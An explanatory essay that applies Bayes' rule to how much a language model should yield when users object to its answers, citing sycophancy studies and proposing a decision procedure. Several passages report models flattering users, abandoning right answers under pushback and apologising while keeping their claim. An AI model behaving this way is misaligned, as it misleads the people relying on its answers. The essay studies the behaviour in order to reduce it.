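A user who objects to 40% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones is five times as likely to object when the answer is wrong. An objection from that user therefore cuts the odds that the answer is right to a fifth of what they were.

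*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) argues that, under Bayes' rule, a statement has no definite weight without some assumption about how reliable its source is. A language model that gives in to every objection treats users as if they never objected to a right answer, while one that never gives in treats their objections as uninformative.

### The same objection in two domains

Suppose a user is five times as likely to object when an answer is wrong as when it is right, and objects to an answer that the model gives consistently. In the finance study, Zhang and colleagues counted 19,579 right answers and 1,213 wrong ones with high agreement, so the odds that such an answer is right are about 16 to 1. The objection lowers the odds to about 3 to 1, which still leaves a 76% chance that the answer is right. On the GPQA science questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gpt-4.1's high-agreement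 answers were right 52% of the time. The same objection lowers that to about 18%.

Of 1,000 high-agreement answers in finance, about 942 are right and 58 are wrong. The user objects to 75 of the right ones and 23 of the wrong ones, so about three in four objections are mistaken, even though this user is five times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. Of 1,000 such answers on GPQA, the user objects to 42 of the 520 right ones and 192 of the 480 wrong ones.

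| Chance that the answer is right | Finance | gpt-4.1 on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before the objection, all answers | 91% | 48% |
| Before the objection, high agreement | 94% | 52% |
| After the objection, ignoring agreement | 68% | 16% |
| After the objection, high agreement | 76% | 18% |
| After the objection, low agreement | 28% | 10% |

If keeping a wrong answer is as bad as abandoning a right one, the model should hold firm in finance but not on GPQA. High agreement raises the chance that the answer is correct by only eight percentage points in finance and two on GPQA, so most of the difference between the domains comes from how accurate the models are in each. Drawing fresh samples in finance is useful mainly because they might disagree, which would leave the answer with a 28% chance of being correct.

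The result doesn't depend much on the assumed ratio. An objection makes an answer more likely wrong than right when its ratio is higher than the odds that the answer was right before the objection. That threshold is 16 in finance and 1.1 on GPQA.

When the model's answer to a GPQA question has an 18% chance of being right, the user's answer may still be wrong, because the question has three other options. If users who correctly reject an answer pick the right replacement half the time, the user's answer has a 41% chance of being right, and the remaining two options together also have a 41% chance. The model should then withdraw its own answer without adopting the user's.

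### How often real users object to right answers

The ratio of 5 is an assumption, and real users' objections seem to be weaker evidence. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Huang selected those in which the user had stated a position and the assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed with it, then used a language model to judge whether the assistant was correct and whether the user's next message pushed back. Huang also had the language model GPT-6 Luna play the user in the same conversations.

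| Who replied, and to what | Pushback if the assistant was right | Pushback if it was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users, after disagreement | 19.3% | 23.8% | 1.2 |
| Real users, after agreement | 7.2% | 12.2% | 1.7 |
| Simulated users, after disagreement | 21.1% | 48.8% | 2.3 |
| Simulated users, after agreement | 16.2% | 58.1% | 3.6 |

From sampling error alone, the ratio for real users could be anywhere from roughly 0.9 to 1.7 after disagreement and 1.1 to 2.6 after agreement. The true ratios may also be higher than measured, because two judging models agreed only moderately on which answers were correct, and mislabelled answers pull a ratio towards 1. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled about 150 of the disagreements, the ratio rose to 1.9. These users were also defending a position of their own, so someone who asks a plain factual question may object more selectively.

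With a ratio of 1.7, the finance answer would still have a 90% chance of being right, and the GPQA answer would have a 39% chance. Neither decision changes, but the case for holding firm on the finance answer becomes much stronger. The simulated users came closer to the assumed ratio of 5 because their objections depended heavily on whether the assistant was right. A developer who tests a product only on simulated users like these would give real objections too much weight.

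Other studies measure how often users complain but not how often those complaints are right. *WildReward* (2026) found negative feedback in 17% of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, including complaints about refusals that were correct. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), people pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and in about 15% on average in other areas. The ratio can't be calculated from such totals alone. A user who objects to 17% of answers, whether they are right or wrong, produces the same total as the user with a ratio of 5 would if 28% of answers were wrong.

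Many complaints aren't about truth. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to classify user feedback and found that only 48% of it would apply to anyone asking the same question. Their example of the rest is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The recipe wasn't wrong, so a system should write a new one.

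Researchers disagree about how useful the remaining feedback is. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a stronger model wrote new answers to WildChat questions whose earlier answers had drawn negative feedback. The answers it wrote using the feedback beat those it wrote from scratch only 44% of the time, even when the automatic scorer could see the feedback.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the scoring. In their tests on real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time when it saw the feedback and 70% when it didn't. The smaller Qwen3-8B did so 53% and 26% of the time. But when only the version written with feedback resolved the complaint, an automatic judge preferred that version in 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. Users evidently notice problems that models miss. However, the test measured whether a revision addressed the complaint, so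 it doesn't show how often the complaints were justified.

### Errors that the user and the model share

Dividing the odds for high-agreement answers by 5 assumes that the user and the model err independently given the truth, and therefore that the user is as likely to notice a consistent error as any other. The real chance may be higher or lower. A radiologist might spot a consistent error in a scan report far more than 40% of the time, while a user who believes the same myth as the model has no reason to object.

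When users share a misconception, their objections can be evidence that an answer is right. Suppose users object to 30% of right answers about popular myths, because those answers contradict what they believe, but to only 5% of wrong ones. An objection then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by six. If a model denies that people use only 10% of their brains and the user objects, the objection is some evidence that the model has avoided the myth.

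The user may only be passing on another chatbot's answer, in which case the objection should count as much as that chatbot's disagreement. In Kohli's panel, disagreement from one other model divided the odds by 2.1 to 3.6. A system that then consults the same chatbot as its "outside" check would be counting its answer twice. If the user asked the original model again and got a different answer, the objection counts as one more sample from that model.

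How the user phrased the question also matters. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who tells a chatbot their hypothesis and gets back evidence chosen to fit it. If the user treats this as independent evidence, they are reasoning in a circle, even if they are unbiased. Someone who asked another chatbot, "India grew the most rice, didn't it?" might come back more confident without being better informed.

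A developer can avoid assuming independence by measuring how often the model is right when a user objects to a high-agreement answer. The developer collects real conversations where this happened, has someone check the model's answers, and counts how many were right. If 76 out of 100 were right, the 95% confidence interval would be about 67% to 83%. The measured rate already reflects the effects of any chatbots the users consulted and any misconceptions they share with the model.

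### How models respond to objections now

#### Bare objections

Lee challenged every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", so the challenge gave no information about whether an answer was right. When Qwen3-4B could reply in full, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. When Lee cut replies off at 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly.

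The model's first answer was a single letter with no written reasoning, so much of the gain may come from the chance to reason. A system could give the model that chance before anyone objects.

Lee also gives a rule for when challenging every answer raises accuracy. If a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and gives up a share k of its right ones, accuracy rises only if it starts below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with full replies, this break-even point is 76%. A model with the same c and k that starts at 94% accuracy would become less accurate.

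When objections carry information, the relevant accuracy is that of the answers users dispute. In the finance example this was also 76%, so a model that behaves like Qwen3-4B would roughly break even. To do better, it would have to tell good objections from bad ones.

#### Objections with reasons

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested whether an argument alone can change a model's answer. They had models write arguments of one to ten sentences for wrong options on MMLU questions. A model that had answered a question correctly then read one of its own wrong arguments, without being told who wrote it, and answered again. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5-35B dropped its right answer 17.5% of the time, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama 3.1 8B 97.3%. Longer arguments were hardly more persuasive on average.

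Every argument in the study was for a wrong answer, so the study can't show how often these models accept good arguments. But GPT-5.1 accepted 23.4% of the wrong ones, so even if it accepts every good one, its agreement multiplies the odds that an argument is right by at most 4.3 (100/23.4). For Llama 3.1 8B the limit is 1.03, so its agreement is practically no evidence that an argument is right.

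Models may also be worse at judging corrections to errors they can't fix without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between two revisions, only one of which had fixed a planted error. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72% of the time when it could fix it only with feedback.

#### Objections with sources

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* compared claims from the user with the same claims attributed to experts, textbooks or a lookup tool. Four GPT and Claude models all followed the better-supported claims more often. Telling them that only a private grader would see the answer had little effect on how far they followed the user. This suggests that they give a user's claim too much weight as evidence, rather than just trying to please whoever reads the reply.

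Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a credible source's position 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but both models followed the source only about 1.3 times as often as the user. By this measure, Opus is harder to sway than Sonnet but no better at telling weak support from strong.

Most of the models also moved nearly as far when the user reported a tool's result as when the tool itself returned it. A system that can run the tool should do so instead of relying on the user's report.

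#### Comparisons with Bayes' rule

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's confidence moves compared with how far it should. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it which one another model with a stated accuracy, such as 70%, had picked. They could calculate the correct new confidence from the model's initial confidence and the stated accuracy.

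When advice opposed the model's answer, the model changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, but when the advice agreed, the change was about right. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. A drop 2.6 times as large would leave it only about 37% sure, and it would switch.

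The same experiment found a bias in the other direction. When Gemma could see its earlier answer, it changed its mind after opposing advice 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the researchers hid that answer. Seeing the answer made it more confident, although it had learned nothing new. A model that reconsiders within the original conversation therefore has both biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

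In most real conversations, nobody states how accurate the user is. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, instead ask the model to estimate how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true or false. From these estimates they calculate the probability the model should assign to the outcome given the evidence, and compare it with the probability it gives. They also attribute the same opinion to the user and to a third party, to see whether the user's opinion gets extra weight.

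In that study, sycophancy made errors worse in models that already changed their beliefs too much. It could reduce errors in models that changed their beliefs too little, though for the wrong reason. The method needs no answer key, so it works on moral questions and forecasts. But a model can reason consistently from a wrong estimate of how reliable its evidence is, so passing this test doesn't show that it gives an objection the right weight.

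### A decision procedure

When a user disputes a factual answer, a system can go through these steps in order:

1. Ask the question again in several new conversations, without the original answer or the objection. If the answers scatter, the original may have been a slip, and the odds for low agreement apply.
2. Look up how often answers with this level of agreement are wrong in this domain. The figure should come from the same model, temperature and reasoning mode. If nobody has measured it, the system should use the model's overall accuracy in the domain and give agreement no extra weight.
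3. Seek a check from outside the model, such as a calculator, a database or a neutral search. A second model is a weaker substitute.
4. Assess what the objection says. A bare objection gets the measured ratio for bare objections. If the user gives a calculation, the system should run it, and if the user names a source, the system should open it and see whether it supports the claim.
5. Compare the costs of holding on to a wrong answer and giving up a right one.

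The model checks an outside source before considering the objection's content so that the user's claim doesn't steer the search. This check can also matter more than all the earlier steps. If a source that is four times as likely to support a right answer as a wrong one agrees with the model, the probability that the finance answer is right rises from 76% to 93%. If the source favours the user just as strongly, the probability falls to 45%. On GPQA, one supporting source would raise the probability only from 18% to 46%, and a second independent source would raise it to 78%.

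In the fourth step, the ratio for a reasoned objection should replace the 5, because the 5 already covers users with and without good reasons. If the user cites a source that the system has already found, it shouldn't count again.

When the user makes a long argument, it helps to find the first step where it departs from the model's reasoning. Finding that step can reduce the dispute to one claim that a tool or document can settle, such as which year's revenue belongs in a calculation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) uses the same step to write short objections for its tests.

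For the last step, the model should hold firm if the chance that its answer is right exceeds

cost of wrongly holding firm / (cost of wrongly holding firm + cost of wrongly yielding)

If wrongly holding firm and wrongly backing down are equally bad, the model should hold firm when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. If insisting on a wrong drug dose would be nine times as bad as withdrawing a right one, that threshold rises to 90%, and a 76% chance isn't enough. When a user objects to a warning that a message is a scam, wrongly withdrawing the warning may be the worse mistake. If it is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%, so the model should keep the warning even at a 25% chance of being right.

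### Replies between holding firm and yielding

The calculation produces a probability, but a reply can do more than keep the answer or drop it.

| Reply | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer with stated doubt | The odds favour the answer, but no source has settled it | "I still think it was China, but I haven't checked a source." |
| Ask for the user's reason | The objection is bare and the user may know something | "What makes you think it wasn't China? If you have a figure, I can check it." |
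| Cite a source | An outside check supports one answer | "The FAO's harvest table lists China first for 2020." |
| Withdraw to "unsettled" | No answer is likely enough to rely on | "I can't settle this from memory. The FAO's harvest table would." |

Asking the user for a reason takes little effort and can be very informative. Suppose that half the users who object to wrong answers can give a reason that survives checking, but only one in twenty of those who object to right answers can. An objection with such a reason is then 50 times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right, and an objection without one is 2.6 times as likely. In finance, the probability that the answer is right would fall from 76% to 24% if the user gave such a reason, and rise to 86% if they didn't.

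Current models often mix these replies in confusing ways. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,340 replies by 14 models to scripted challenges. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. They validated the user in 85% of replies, for instance with praise or an apology. They kept the original claim in 59% of the replies that contained an explicit apology, although a user may reasonably take "I apologise" as an admission of error.

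In the same study, models referred people to an expert or another outside authority in 57% of replies about health advice, compared with 6% of replies about facts in general. A referral is useful when the expert can examine something the model can't, but it is a poor substitute for looking up a fact. Alnasser and colleagues did not grade the answers, so their figures don't show how often the replies were appropriate.

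Softening a disagreement can hide it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) had people rate false statements after reading a model's response to them. English and German speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 29% of the time after indirect pushback. After an explicit refutation, English speakers did so 47% of the time and German speakers 44%. Among Chinese speakers, only a response that combined affirmation with indirect pushback significantly changed beliefs. For English and German readers at least, a model that is holding firm should state its disagreement plainly and then say how sure it is.

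"I checked ten times" is a bad way for a model to defend its answer, even if it did draw ten samples. Listeners will assume that each check could have caught any mistake, but resampling reveals only mistakes that the model doesn't make every time.

An accurate version would be, "I gave the same answer each time, and on questions like this about 6% of my consistent answers are wrong." On GPQA, gpt-4.1 would have to change "about 6%" to "about half", and few users would then see its consistency as a reason to back down.

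### Whether discounting agreement makes models pushovers

Even if agreement counts for little, a model can have good reason to hold firm against a persistent user when its past answers have been checked against the real ones and were mostly right. In finance, the answer still had a 68% chance of being right after the objection, even with agreement left out, because the models were right on 91% of all the questions. If a model gets 99.9% of simple sums right, an objection with a ratio of 5 still leaves its answer with a 99.5% chance of being right.

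If a model has no good record on the kind of question in dispute, a source can still justify holding firm. If the FAO's table shows that the answer about rice in 2020 is China, the model can hold firm even if its record on agriculture is weak, unless the user shows that the model misread the table or that the table is wrong.

The discount for repetition also applies to the user. Someone who says "you're wrong" twice has usually given the same evidence twice. If the model counted each objection separately, its confidence in the finance answer would fall from 94% to 76% after the first and to 39% after the second, and it would give in to persistence alone. A second objection with no new evidence should change its confidence very little. A new reason or document should make the model reconsider, even if it comes after several empty objections.

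Training or instructing models to yield less is a cruder solution. Lee found that telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect. Changing the model's internal activity stopped it from giving up right answers, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%, so its accuracy didn't improve. Giving the model evidence that separates right answers from wrong ones avoids that trade-off. In Lee's tests, the same method would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.9 points with perfect knowledge of which first answers were right, but raised it by at most 0.4 with the best available estimate.
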